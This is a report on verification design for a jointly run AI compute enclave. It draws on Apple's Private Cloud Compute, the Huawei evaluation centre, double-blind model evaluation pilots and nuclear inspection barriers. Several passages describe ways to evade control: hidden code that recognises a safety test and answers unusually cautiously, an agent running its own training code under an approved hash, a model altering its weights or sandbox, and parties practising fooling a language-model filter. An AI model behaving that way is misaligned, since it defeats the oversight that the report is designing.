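Some of Apple's servers are in buildings that other companies run, and the auditor did not test physical security there. Apple instead reviews those companies' own audit reports once a year. The auditor also gives no opinion on the AI services, and outside readers have to agree not to rely on its findings. An audit of the shared enclave would need to cover the building and give states A and B the right to rely on the results.

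### Apple's software on Google's machines

Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's own chips. On 8 June that year, Apple announced that it would also use Google Cloud servers with Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple's newest models draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini models. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* said the company would phase in the full protections over the summer, publish all the software and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode.

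This arrangement is closer to a shared enclave, because one company now approves the software and another runs the machines. It also addresses some weaknesses of ordinary confidential computing. Apple treats the host's operating system and firmware as part of the trusted computing base and subjects them to the same transparency rules. It keeps an append-only ledger of all Google hardware in the fleet, which would help an inspectorate with its list of chips.

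For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. To forge a report, a manufacturer would then need an accomplice or a way to break the other vendor's protection. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* points out that this also requires users to trust more vendors, firmware and supply chains. A flaw in just one component that handles unencrypted data could still leak that data. And because all these vendors are American, state B might count them as one root.

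### Published audits of WhatsApp and Google

Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp also runs AI on users' private data inside TEEs. The published security review by Trail of Bits, which criticised the system's incomplete measurements, also found a problem with the relay meant to keep users anonymous. Users encrypt their requests with a key from the server. According to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a malicious server could give each user a different key and recognise them by it. Meta had not implemented the defence against this that the protocol's standard requires. Apple publishes its keys in the transparency log.

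Reading the software alone would not reveal that a server was giving different users different keys, so an enclave's log should record keys and certificates as well as programs.

Google's equivalent service, Private AI Compute, runs on Google's own AI chips. NCC Group (2025) examined selected parts of it. The auditors reviewed the source code of the server that receives requests, the method for matching programs to a transparency log, and the controls on crash records and administrator access. Google says that an external auditor has validated the design and that further attestation and transparency are to come.

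These auditors could see source code that the public often cannot, but an audit covers only the version and components in its scope. PCC's published images let anyone inspect later versions. A shared enclave needs both audits and published images. Companies normally hire their own auditors, as Apple did for its hardware audits, but if the enclave's operator did so, state B might suspect the auditor of being lenient to keep a customer. The two states could instead choose an auditor jointly, or each appoint a team with the same access.

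### Privacy for users and limits on workloads

PCC shows that a company can publish its production server software and still run a commercial service. But Apple writes that software, keeps the log, and designs the chips in the original servers. Outsiders can discover a bad release but cannot stop Apple from approving one.

Apple also does not promise to restrict what PCC servers compute. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), Apple expanded its security guide in a version captured in July 2026. The recorded contents page lists image generation, speech synthesis, analysis of home security video, and an agent that keeps limited information between requests. Apple can add such uses at any time, as long as it logs the software and protects users' data. It could log a program that trains a model, and phones would still accept a server running it.

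A phone enforces the rules by withholding its data. Like the veto that A and B hold through their key services, this cannot stop a job that doesn't need the withheld data. Apple's servers have a stronger control, because they run only code that Apple has signed. The enclave's servers should likewise start only images signed by both A and B. Commercial servers might need changes to their startup firmware to enforce this rule, and the inspectorate would have to test that they enforce it.

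### Clauses for the software log

No single party should keep the only copy of the log. One model is Google's *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), a system for analysing data from many users' devices. It uses a log run by an independent non-profit, and treats that operator as a possible adversary separate from the others. In the enclave, A, B and the inspectorate should each keep a full copy, and an entry should count only when all three copies contain it. The log need not be public, and if a program is secret, any public version could show only its hash.

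The standard can also set service levels for the log. Apple already requires the logs of websites' security certificates, which other organisations operate, to be available 99 per cent of the time and to add new entries within 24 hours. A log that meets the availability requirement could still be down for more than three and a half days a year, so the enclave needs a rule for outages. The safest rule is to let running jobs finish but not let any new image start.

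Images should be available for inspection before they first run, not up to 90 days later. Security fixes are difficult because a long review leaves a known flaw open. The standard could set a short review deadline, say 72 hours, and require the affected servers to stay idle until both states have signed. Either state could then halt the enclave by refusing to sign, so a state that refuses should have to give a technical reason that the inspectorate can examine.

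Experts from both states and the inspectorate should have access to the full source code, a virtual research environment like Apple's, and servers that they pick at random from the hall. They can experiment freely in the virtual environment, and the real servers can reveal faults that it lacks. Bounties would probably work less well than they do for Apple, because if B's experts found a way to steal A's model, their government might value it at far more than a $1 million bounty and keep it secret. Each state therefore needs its own experts to look for flaws that threaten its secrets.

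If an unlogged image runs, the key services should withhold their keys and the network should isolate the server automatically. The operator should leave the server switched on, because its memory may contain the only evidence of what it was doing. That memory may also contain A's weights or B's questions, so the standard has to name in advance which inspectors may read it. The inspectors should then re-examine every job the server handled since its last valid attestation.

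## The Huawei evaluation centre and matching source code to what runs

Researchers who inspect Apple's servers work mostly from machine code. British inspectors of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, could read the source code, but for years they could not show that the equipment in British networks ran it. States A and B would face the same difficulty in a shared enclave, because experts review source code, while a reference value is the hash of a compiled program.

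### Who ran the centre

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an arrangement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei's UK subsidiary owned it, and its infrastructure met the government's standards for a secure facility, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015*. When the centre moved in 2018, government security teams assessed the new building, and Huawei's headquarters separately accredited it to hold all the company's source code. The shared enclave would need similar approval from each state, because each has its own secrets to protect.

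Huawei provided the budget, but Britain had a strong say in who worked at the centre. According to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016*, an official from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, chaired the panel that interviewed candidates for a new managing director. Huawei's global cyber security officer sat on the panel, and Huawei then ratified the choice. All permanent staff needed the security clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, which slowed recruitment. Between April and December 2015, 359 applications led to 12 job offers, and the centre still had only 39 staff at the end of 2020.

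The Oversight Board, set up in 2014, supervised the centre and reported to the UK's National Security Adviser. The Board's *Annual Report 2021* lists the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Other members came from Huawei's UK business, the evaluation centre, government departments and the phone companies BT and Vodafone. The Board worked by consensus, but if members disagreed, GCHQ could decide. All members, including Huawei's representatives, agreed on the annual reports, which makes the criticism in them more credible.

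Every year, security-cleared staff from Ernst & Young, the firm that later audited Apple's servers, checked whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. The British government paid for these audits, which covered finances, hiring, purchasing, the choice of products to inspect, reporting and Huawei's cooperation. They did not cover access to the building and its computers, or the quality of the technical work, which GCHQ reviewed.

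The auditors never found a major problem, but the minor ones show how a less cooperative owner could have obstructed the centre. The managing director controlled spending and hiring under a letter of authority from Huawei, and in December 2020 the letter expired before Huawei issued a new one. Huawei was also late in fulfilling six of that year's nine hardware requests. The Board did not think these lapses had harmed the centre's work. It was more concerned about a contractual matter that had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products to inspect. In the enclave, the inspectorate should receive its budget in advance and have the right to take whatever samples it chooses.

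### Why reading the source code is not enough

A compiler translates human-readable source code into a binary that a machine can run. The Reproducible Builds project (2019) points out that anyone can look for malicious flaws in published source code, but most users receive a finished binary. An attacker could therefore leave the source code clean and add a flaw during compilation.

The inspectors can compile the source themselves and compare the result with the supplier's binary, but the two can differ even when the supplier is honest. Some of Huawei's compilers gave different results from one run to the next, according to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*. Others optimised the code differently depending on the machine's settings. The virtual machines Huawei used to build products also contained files left over from earlier builds. When two binaries differ for such reasons, an inspector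 cannot easily tell whether the differences also hide something malicious.

Third-party software adds to the problem. In Huawei's 4G base station, the centre found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions, and 304 partial copies. An inspector who reviewed one copy would have learned little about the others. A later release had only six full copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006.

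Even the source code can mislead a reviewer. Some functions for copying data check whether the data will fit in the space available. Huawei's code contained instructions for the compiler to replace a safe function of this kind with an unsafe one. A reviewer would see the safe function's name in the main program, but the binary would contain the unsafe version. The Board wrote that some developers might be actively hiding bad practice, although the NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

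### Ten years of trying to match the code

The centre first tried to match source code with deployed binaries in 2011. The attempt failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had sent only the source code for the features that British phone companies had bought. In December 2016, Huawei committed to supply the full code and build environments, according to the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*.

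Meanwhile, the Board's overall verdict remained favourable. In 2016, it said that early work on matching showed promise and that the risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". Its 2017 report reached the same overall conclusion.

The Oversight Board changed its verdict in its *Annual Report 2018*. Huawei had resent the source code by December 2017, and every new package contained more code than before. The centre and Huawei then tried to produce repeatable builds of four products and succeeded with one. The Board said it could offer "only limited assurance" until it could trace the code the centre inspected to the programs phone companies used. It also worried about old third-party software that would soon lose normal support.

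A year later, no British phone company had managed to install the one successful build, because it depended on versions of other software that their networks didn't have. The centre had not finished checking the other three products. The NCSC concluded that the matching programme might no longer be useful and that Huawei should redesign its build process from scratch.

The results then improved. The centre verified eight product builds in 2019, and the Board reported that Huawei had provided eight that met the requirement in 2020. The annual reports do not make clear whether these were the same eight. Huawei also promised matching for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

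These matches met a looser standard than identical files. The centre's binary had to be equivalent to Huawei's, and Huawei had to be able to explain any differences easily. That may be reasonable for complicated products already in use, but someone has to judge each explanation, and states A and B might disagree.

Eight successful matches did not raise the level of assurance in 2020. The Board said matching was still a special project for Britain and did not come routinely from Huawei's build process. The centre also kept finding serious flaws. The Board had already warned that a match between source and binary does not show whether the software is secure. The Board could offer even limited assurance only because the centre's work had given Britain a fairly good understanding of the defects in equipment already installed.

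### Huawei's response

According to the Board's reports, in 2016 Huawei rejected a report by the centre on faults in its build process. The Board later found that the faults were still there and affected products across the company.

Huawei later accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering. The Board welcomed the money but called it an initial budget for activities that Huawei had not yet specified. In late 2018, the Board asked for a plan to repair just one product, the 4G base station. Huawei received a one-week extension, but the plan it submitted mostly described its existing procedures. After four more weeks, the NCSC saw no real progress.

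By the end of 2020, Huawei had fixed many individual problems, including all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported that year. The Board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. It expected a new telecoms security law to allow better assurance.

Inspection worked in the sense that a small team found hundreds of flaws and phone companies could act on them. But the inspectors had little power to make Huawei change how it built its software. The enclave's operator will be in a weaker position than Huawei was, because states A and B can refuse to let a program start. They should use that power from the first day, before the enclave depends on software that nobody can rebuild.

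### Reproducible builds

A *reproducible build* is a build process by which anyone can turn the same source code into the identical binary. If $s$ is the source code, $t$ the set of compilers and other build tools, and $e$ the environment in which they run, the process must always give the same binary $b$:

$$b = \text{Build}(s, t, e)$$

Suppose the operator proposes a new version of the program that runs B's safety test on A's model. Experts from both states review the source code, and each state then compiles it in its own laboratory. The hash of A's binary begins 7c1e, and the hash of B's begins e904. They compare the files and find that the compiler has written the build time into each one, 09:14 in A's and 11:02 in B's. They agree on a fixed time for the build tools to use instead of the real clock and compile again, and both hashes now begin 52ab.

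The operator's binary must have the same hash. If it does, A and B include the program in the server image, build the image the same way, and sign its measurement as a reference value. The matching builds connect the source code to the binary, and attestation connects the binary to the server. If the operator's hash differs, the program does not run, and nobody has to prove that the difference is malicious.

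Bitcoin's developers already work in a similar way. *Reproducible Builds* (Dong, 2020) describes how they compiled its software in a standard virtual machine with a tool that reported a false, fixed time. One weakness was that the virtual machine downloaded software packages that could change between builds. Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, records the environment of each build in files so that others can recreate it, according to Reproducible Builds. Reproducible Builds (2020) noted that the messaging service Telegram has published instructions for checking its phone apps against their source code.

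Matching hashes cannot reveal a flaw in a tool that both states used. For example, if the agreed compiler secretly adds a weakness, A and B will produce the same weakened binary. They can test the compiler by building it from its source code with two unrelated compilers, then using each resulting compiler to build the same source again. The two final copies should be identical. If they differ, one of the starting compilers may have interfered.

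### How much AI software can be rebuilt

An AI server runs both open-source and closed software. The Linux kernel and PyTorch, a framework for building and running models, have public source code, so both states could compile them. The resulting binaries might not match, so the states would have to test each component.

Nvidia's GPU firmware and many of its mathematical libraries are harder to check because Nvidia distributes them as compiled binaries. A and B can confirm that they received the same file, but they cannot rebuild it from source code. Nvidia could let both states inspect the source code in a guarded building like the one in Banbury. This would reverse the Huawei arrangement, since an American supplier would be opening its code to inspectors from a rival state, and Nvidia or the US government might well refuse.

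Some AI software also compiles parts of a model while the job is running. It may try several versions of a calculation and keep whichever is fastest on that machine. This code doesn't exist yet when the server records its startup measurements, so the enclave should, where possible, compile it in advance and include it in the approved image. This could make some jobs slower. If a job can't run without compiling code on the server, the compiler becomes part of the trusted computing base, and the states have to review it.

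### Clauses for source code and builds

The standard should require a *pinned toolchain* for each build, meaning a list of the exact compilers, packages and settings, with a hash for every file. Each build should run on a clean machine with a fixed clock and no internet connection. These rules would have prevented the leftover files in Huawei's virtual machines and the changing packages in Bitcoin's.

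State A, state B and the inspectorate should each build the program independently, and the hashes of all three builds must match. They need the full source code. Huawei delivered only part of its code, which delayed matching for years. If A wants to keep some code secret from B, the inspectorate could build that part under A's supervision. B would then rely on the inspectorate for that part, so B may want tighter limits on what the program can release.

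A *list of components* should name every library in the image, its version and where it came from. It also has to identify the components that nobody could rebuild. The operator should use only one version of each library unless it can justify more, and the inspectorate should compare the list with public records of known flaws.

Reviewers need to re-inspect the software after every update, even one the operator calls minor. In 2019, British phone companies were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station software, some with very large patches, and the centre had to examine each one. One of Huawei's security fixes also introduced a command that switched off other protections. If possible, the enclave should run the same base image on all 128 servers, and reviewers should see every changed line.

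After US trade restrictions forced Huawei to replace American components, the Board warned that the extra work of inspecting new hardware might limit how many products the centre could examine. In July 2020, the British government announced that Huawei equipment would be removed from the country's 5G networks by 2027, after the NCSC concluded that tighter US rules would impair its ability to provide enough assurance for some products.

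The inspectorate should publish a *statement of residual doubt* at least once a year. In it, the inspectorate should name the components without a matching build, the known flaws not yet repaired and the claims it can't support. If A and B disagree about a risk, the statement should include both opinions. Neither state should be able to block publication. Britain has published no annual report on Huawei since 2021, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, and it is unclear whether the Board still writes one.

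## The OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic enclave pilot and approving each job

States A and B could match every program in the enclave to its source code and still disagree about which jobs to run. In 2024, three organisations tested a procedure for jointly approving a job. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops tools for working with other organisations' private data, provided the software. Anthropic provided the model, and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, provided the test data.

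Anthropic used GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI published in 2019, as a stand-in for its own models, and UK AISI used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology problems. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot did not protect either side's real secrets. The pilot tested how two organisations agree on a job, but it gives little evidence of how well the protection would withstand an attack.

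### From proposal to result

Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the setup. Anthropic and UK AISI each ran a server that held its own material and controlled access to it. The job ran on a third machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 in confidential mode. The procedure had five steps:

1. Each organisation provided a mock version of its material, in the same format but with invented contents.
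2. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock versions, then submitted it with policies for the inputs, the outputs and the conditions of the run.
3. Both organisations reviewed the code and policies, and signed all the code that would run. They could also check the machine's attestation.
4. The researcher started the job, and the two servers sent the real model and data to the machine over encrypted connections.
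5. The machine returned the result only to that researcher, deleted what remained and shut down.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 71 seconds, or about 4 per cent of the total. People spent the rest writing the job and agreeing to it, even though everyone was on the same call and nobody had real secrets to protect. Participants also found the process too technical and asked for something as simple as the padlock that web browsers show for a secure connection.

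Harack's April 2026 claim that this approach "could be applied at scale today" is stronger than the pilot supports. The pilot's organisers listed larger clusters as future work, partly because the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal information about a model.

The pilot also required each side to show the other its code. UK AISI could see the model's architecture, which did not matter for GPT-2 but would for a secret model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) raises the opposite problem, that many proposed audit schemes let the model's owner read all the test code.

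### Trials with real secrets

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for running safety benchmarks inside TEEs, but it too used a model with public weights, Llama-3.1. On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced trials of a secret Google model, in which both sides had real secrets to protect.

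AVERI tested the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry group MLCommons. No model had processed those prompts before, and they covered subjects such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

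As in 2024, both sides had to approve the code before it ran, but they could now hide parts of it from each other. AI code is mostly calls to functions in public libraries such as PyTorch. A developer could hide a passage, and a tool would confirm that it called only functions on an agreed list, none of which could send data out of the machine. Google could not do this for all its code, because the model used proprietary functions that were too difficult to replace for the trial.

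AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers, so they saw much more than a score. Trask and colleagues report no scores. They say legal agreements and code review, not computing speed, are now the main bottleneck for such tests.

In a separate trial, the evaluator's tool copied out a model's activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes while producing an answer. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the trial. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran it on a platform from Tinfoil, which also published the account. The model was GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, running on eight Nvidia H200s.

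Confidential mode slowed this work by about a third, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary use. The tool works only if the processor sends the GPU its instructions one at a time, which adds many of the small encrypted messages that slow confidential mode. That slowdown is tolerable for an occasional audit, but activations also reveal much more about a model than a test score does. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a controlled channel for releasing such data and says that the part that would expose a model's internals to evaluators still has to be built and tested.

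### The safety test as a signed job

In the shared enclave, state B would propose the safety test in a job file. With invented numbers, it could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Program | Hash of the test program and of the model that grades the answers |
| Model | A's commitment to its weights |
| Questions | B's commitment to its 1,000 questions |
| Settings | Pass mark of 950 safe answers, at most 500 words per answer |
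| Machines | Four servers for six hours |
| Output | "Pass", "fail" or "error", sent to both states after six hours |
| Number of runs | One |

During the review, A supplies a harmless model with the same interface, and B supplies harmless questions in the same format. Experts from both states run the program on these. They could try one mock model that refuses every dangerous request and another that always complies, to confirm that the first passes and the second fails. A's experts check that the program cannot read individual weights, and B's experts check that it cannot keep the questions after the run ends.

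If both states are satisfied, they sign the hash of the job file:

$$j = H(\text{job file}), \qquad \sigma_A = \text{Sign}_A(j), \qquad \sigma_B = \text{Sign}_B(j)$$

A small launcher program in the approved server image starts the job only if both signatures are valid for the same $j$. If someone lowers the pass mark from 950 to 940, the hash changes and neither signature matches. The operator can schedule the job but cannot sign for either state.

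The key services then check the servers' attestation and release the keys. The launcher compares the loaded model and questions with the two commitments, closes all other connections and runs the test. After six hours, it sends the same signed message, containing $j$ and the result, to both states at once so that neither can hide or misreport the result. The servers then erase the rest.

The inspectorate should keep the count of runs on its own machine. If the launcher kept the count, an operator could restore an old copy of the launcher's storage and run the job again.

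### Three meanings of "agreed workload"

In the safety test, the states agree on one exact program, which they identify by its hash. That program could still load any model and any questions, so the job file also needs the two commitments. Together, the hash and the commitments fix almost everything about the job, but correcting even a typing error requires new signatures. At the pace of the 2024 pilot, approving 100 jobs would take about 47 hours of meetings.

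The states could instead approve a template with permitted settings. B might be allowed to choose 500 to 2,000 questions and replace them each month without asking A to sign again. This saves time, but the reviewers have to be satisfied with every combination of settings the template allows, and ten independent on-off settings give 1,024 versions of the program.

One careless setting can make a template meaningless. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that one of WhatsApp's settings could make the server load an attacker's code at startup. Meta fixed this by restricting the characters that settings may contain and rejecting dangerous settings. A template should therefore list the values it accepts, and the launcher should reject everything else.

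The broadest option is to approve *any program with a stated property*. A might need this to run research code that it refuses to show B. *Confidential Attestation* (2020) proposes a checker inside the TEE that confirms a hidden program complies with a policy, without revealing the program to unauthorised parties. No checker can decide every such question for every program, so in practice it has to reject some harmless ones.

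Which code gets approved depends on which property is checked. The list of functions in the Gemini trial was meant to stop hidden code from sending the evaluator's prompts out of the machine. Code that trains a forbidden model could satisfy the same condition, because training uses much of the same arithmetic as answering questions and does not need an internet connection. Hidden code could also recognise a safety test and give unusually cautious answers, so B would know that its prompts had stayed inside the machine but not whether the answers reflected the model's usual behaviour.

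For A's private research, the property would have to be about the computation itself, such as that the program never changes a model's weights. This is harder to check in hidden code than network calls are, because weights are just numbers in memory. The inspectorate could read the code on B's behalf, or the states could limit the time and number of chips. At $10^{15}$ operations per second per chip, 32 accelerators could perform about $7 \times 10^{20}$ operations in six hours. About 1,450 such jobs would reach the strict limit of $10^{24}$ operations in the treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so the enclave would have to add up A's jobs. A cap also wouldn't prevent A from making small but dangerous changes to an existing model.

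### Programs that can do almost anything

An inference server is a program that loads a model and answers whatever prompts arrive. Its hash is the same whether a user asks for a poem or for help with a nerve agent. *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, which describes a working prototype for joint audits, gives a similar example. A language model that monitors conversations can look for plans to make biological weapons or for people's political views, depending only on its written instructions.

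The states should therefore sign the instructions and the model along with the server program. If the prompts are known in advance, as in the safety test, they can sign a commitment to them too. For prompts that arrive later, the states could use a filter like the one in the prototype's example, where a language model first compares the monitoring instructions with a published policy and nothing else runs unless they comply. But both parties can download the same open model and practise fooling it on their own computers.

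An AI agent that writes and runs code is even harder to approve. The hash covers the agent's software and the interpreter that runs the code the agent writes, but that code does not exist when A and B sign. An agent with access to the GPUs could write a training program and run it under an approved hash.

An enclave might not halt if a model altered its own weights or sandbox, though Trask and colleagues speculate that it would because the hash would no longer match. Measurements taken at startup don't detect later changes, and new code passed to an approved interpreter might not change the measured files. A standard should bar code written by agents from using GPUs unless the job file permits it, and limit that code to an agreed list of functions. It should also require a record of what the agents ran, so the inspectorate can screen it later.

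### How much a result may reveal

A program can comply with every other rule and still leak secrets through its results. Suppose a test has 15 questions and A's model gives 11 safe answers. The enclave releases only "pass" or "fail", but the template lets B choose the pass mark. The model passes when B sets the mark at 8, fails at 12, passes at 10 and passes at 11, so after four runs B knows that the score is exactly 11. For a test with 1,000 questions, ten runs would be enough.

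B could use the same trick on the model itself, if the test could read a weight. In general, if each of $k$ results can take one of $a$ values, the results can reveal at most

$$k \log_2 a \text{ bits}$$

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) applies this limit to an AI auditor that inspects private files inside a TEE. The auditor may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer carries at most two bits. A session with a budget of 40 questions can therefore leak at most 80 bits, which is negligible compared with the 16 trillion bits of A's model. But four sessions could leak 320 bits, enough to reveal a 256-bit encryption key, so the enclave needs a budget for each secret that covers all sessions and all versions of a test.

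The timing of a result can also reveal information. A test designed to leak weights could finish early if a certain weight is positive and late if it is negative. Rowstron suggests making every answer take the same time, for example 20 minutes, but did not build this into the prototype. The safety test does this by releasing its result after six hours, even if the program finishes sooner.

B's questions also need a limit on how much their results reveal. If A could submit models of its choice and see exact scores, it could gradually work out which answers the test counts as correct. *AuditLock* (2026) studies a related attack on hidden labels in a dataset. In simulations with 200 records, 120 precise answers were enough to recover every label in every trial. The paper recommends treating an audit as used up once the number of precise answers reaches about half the number of records. A score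 out of 200 carries up to 7.7 bits of information, while "pass" or "fail" carries at most one, so coarser results would keep B's test usable for longer.

The number of bits in an answer does not measure how sensitive it is. Whether A's engineers use a particular training method is a single bit, but a rival might pay a great deal for it. Reviewers therefore have to judge what each question would reveal as well as count the bits in the answers. Both states should approve the output rule in advance, and a fixed filter should enforce it. If one of A's officials could read each result before deciding whether to release it, A could block every "fail".

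Strict limits also hide mistakes, because nobody can check a bare "fail" against the model's answers the way AVERI's staff could in the Gemini trial. The *auditor in a box* prototype lets the losing party appeal by submitting more evidence, which the machine examines under rules both sides have signed. A public record of failed appeals would expose anyone who keeps trying small changes until one works.

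An appeal is easier if the evidence still exists. Rowstron's auditor keeps a full record of its reasoning, encrypted so that only the owner of the inspected files can open it. In the enclave, this arrangement would give A a copy of B's questions. The states could instead keep the safety test's answers encrypted for, say, 30 days, and require keys from A, B and the inspectorate to open them. They would have to write this rule into the job file from the start, because a state that has just failed a test has a strong incentive to ask for new rules.

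## Nuclear inspection equipment and instruments that both sides accept

In the illustrative safety test, a program examines state A's secret model and reports to state B only whether the model passed. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem decades earlier. They have to measure a sealed container's radiation to confirm that it holds plutonium from a weapon, but detailed measurements could reveal how the weapon works. Governments have therefore tried to build an *information barrier*, equipment that examines a secret object and releases only an agreed answer, such as a green or red light.

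The equipment has to satisfy both the inspector and the host, the state that owns the inspected object. The inspector needs *authentication*, which means confidence that the indicator light reflects what is in the container. The host needs *certification*, which means confidence that no secret leaks out. (Neither is the same as a chip's attestation.) Checking for one makes the other harder. The inspector would like to open the instrument after it has measured a warhead, when its memory may still contain secrets. The host would like to examine the instrument alone beforehand, but could then tamper with it.

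### The Trilateral Initiative

In September 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, met to consider inspections of material from nuclear weapons (IAEA, *Trilateral Statement to the Press*, 1996). The two countries wanted to show that plutonium they no longer needed for weapons would never be used in weapons again. They could have first converted it to a form that revealed no secrets, but Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA office responsible for the project, warned in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that this could delay inspections by decades.

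The IAEA normally measures nuclear material without restrictions and takes samples. The three parties concluded that every available method could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They decided to let the instrument take full measurements in secret and compare them with public limits. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, lists the three questions it had to answer: whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more of it than a minimum set for each facility. If $r$ is the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, $M$ is the mass of plutonium and $M_0$ is the minimum, the second and third questions are whether

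$$r \geq 10 \quad \text{and} \quad M > M_0$$

Weapons plutonium in both countries meets the limit of 10, according to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, so a "yes" does not reveal its exact composition. The minimum mass has to stay fixed. If inspectors could change it between measurements, they could work out the true mass, just as B could work out A's test score by changing the pass mark.

Three green lights did not prove that the plutonium came from a warhead. The parties considered identifying particular warhead models, but decided that this would create far greater security problems. They also needed to know how many containers to check. As an unofficial yardstick, they treated a diversion of about 1 per cent of the monitored material as a possible strategic change. To take an invented example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 containers are false. Inspectors who check 258 at random will find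 at least one of them with a probability of

$$1 - \binom{990}{258} \Big/ \binom{1000}{258} \approx 95\%$$

The prototype instrument, AVNG, was a large box that hid the container from the inspectors. It combined a gamma-ray detector with a neutron counter and showed a green or red light for each question. It shut down if anyone opened it during a secret measurement.

### Equipment shared by the IAEA and a host state

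The parties then had to agree on who would build the box. If the IAEA supplied it, the United States or Russia would examine it by undisclosed methods, and the IAEA would then have to confirm that nobody had altered it. Mayhew adds that a host that rejected the equipment might not explain why, or even return it.

In 2001, Shea expected the host to manufacture all such instruments on its own territory and certify them. The IAEA would authenticate them, partly with plutonium samples chosen to pass or fail each test. The samples would expose an instrument that always showed green, but they might miss one with a hidden switch that the host could leave off for the samples and turn on for the real containers. Princeton physicist Alexander Glaser warns in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, controls the room and builds the machine can make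 sure it "always gives you a green light".

The IAEA insisted on being able to reach its own credible conclusion, even with the host's equipment. Its usual ways of authenticating instruments did not work under these restrictions, and the cameras and seals planned for storage sites raised similar problems. According to Mayhew, the three parties eventually agreed that they should all take part in designing, manufacturing, testing and repeatedly authenticating the equipment.

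Participants also planned a way to monitor a building that inspectors could not normally enter. Sealed containers of classified plutonium would go into a conversion plant, and unclassified material would come out. The IAEA would measure everything at the entrance and exit, watch the perimeter, and go inside once a year to look for hidden stocks or undeclared openings. They thought that such a plant would have to follow architectural plans approved by all sides. The hall of the shared enclave should also follow plans approved by all sides, because States A and B can build it from scratch.

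Under the draft agreement, owners could not withdraw material from monitoring at will. Monitoring ended only in limited cases, such as when the material had become too diluted to use. A comparable rule for the enclave would let accelerators leave only to be destroyed or to go to another monitored site. Without such a rule, the operator could withdraw accelerators just before a forbidden training run.

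### Why the Trilateral Initiative ended

In 2002, the working group reported that it had found no technical problem that would prevent inspections. A joint statement that September, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *HEU Removed from Serbia as Nuclear Terrorism Fears Remain High* (2002), declared the group's task fulfilled and told experts to start discussing further cooperation "without delay". According to Mayhew, the three parties never held those talks.

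Shea mainly blames politics. The Bush administration rejected a disarmament agenda that included the initiative, and Putin's government supported it less than its predecessor had. A separate plutonium agreement between the two countries had also drawn attention away from the initiative. The parties had not settled what would make a withdrawal of material irreversible, or who would pay for inspections, which would cost $10 million a year by one unofficial estimate.

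The working group's verdict was still too generous. Shea had called authentication the IAEA's most challenging task only a year earlier, and *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, 2014) still described it as unresolved. American and Russian scientists kept working on AVNG, and by 2010 they had demonstrated it to the satisfaction of Russian security officials. Those officials represented the host, so the IAEA would still have had to satisfy itself that the lights were accurate. *IAEA Verification of Fissile Material in Support of Nuclear Disarmament* (Rockwood and Shea, 2015) nevertheless argued that any nuclear state could take up the framework and finish the details.

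### The UK-Norway exercises

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, started working on warhead inspections together in 2007. They began with the dismantling of a single warhead because they considered it the easiest task, according to *UK Norway Vertic Collaboration* (Hoibraten, 2011). *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes a June 2009 exercise in Norway. To avoid spreading weapons knowledge, the countries swapped roles and used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. Norway played the nuclear-armed host, and British inspectors followed its mock bomb through several days of dismantling.

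The hosts took away phones and watches, gave the inspectors numbered notepads and checked the notes before releasing them. They also supplied all the equipment used in the secure area, and their staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. But the hosts were short of staff, so the inspectors at times outnumbered them, and some had the chance to take measurements unsupervised.

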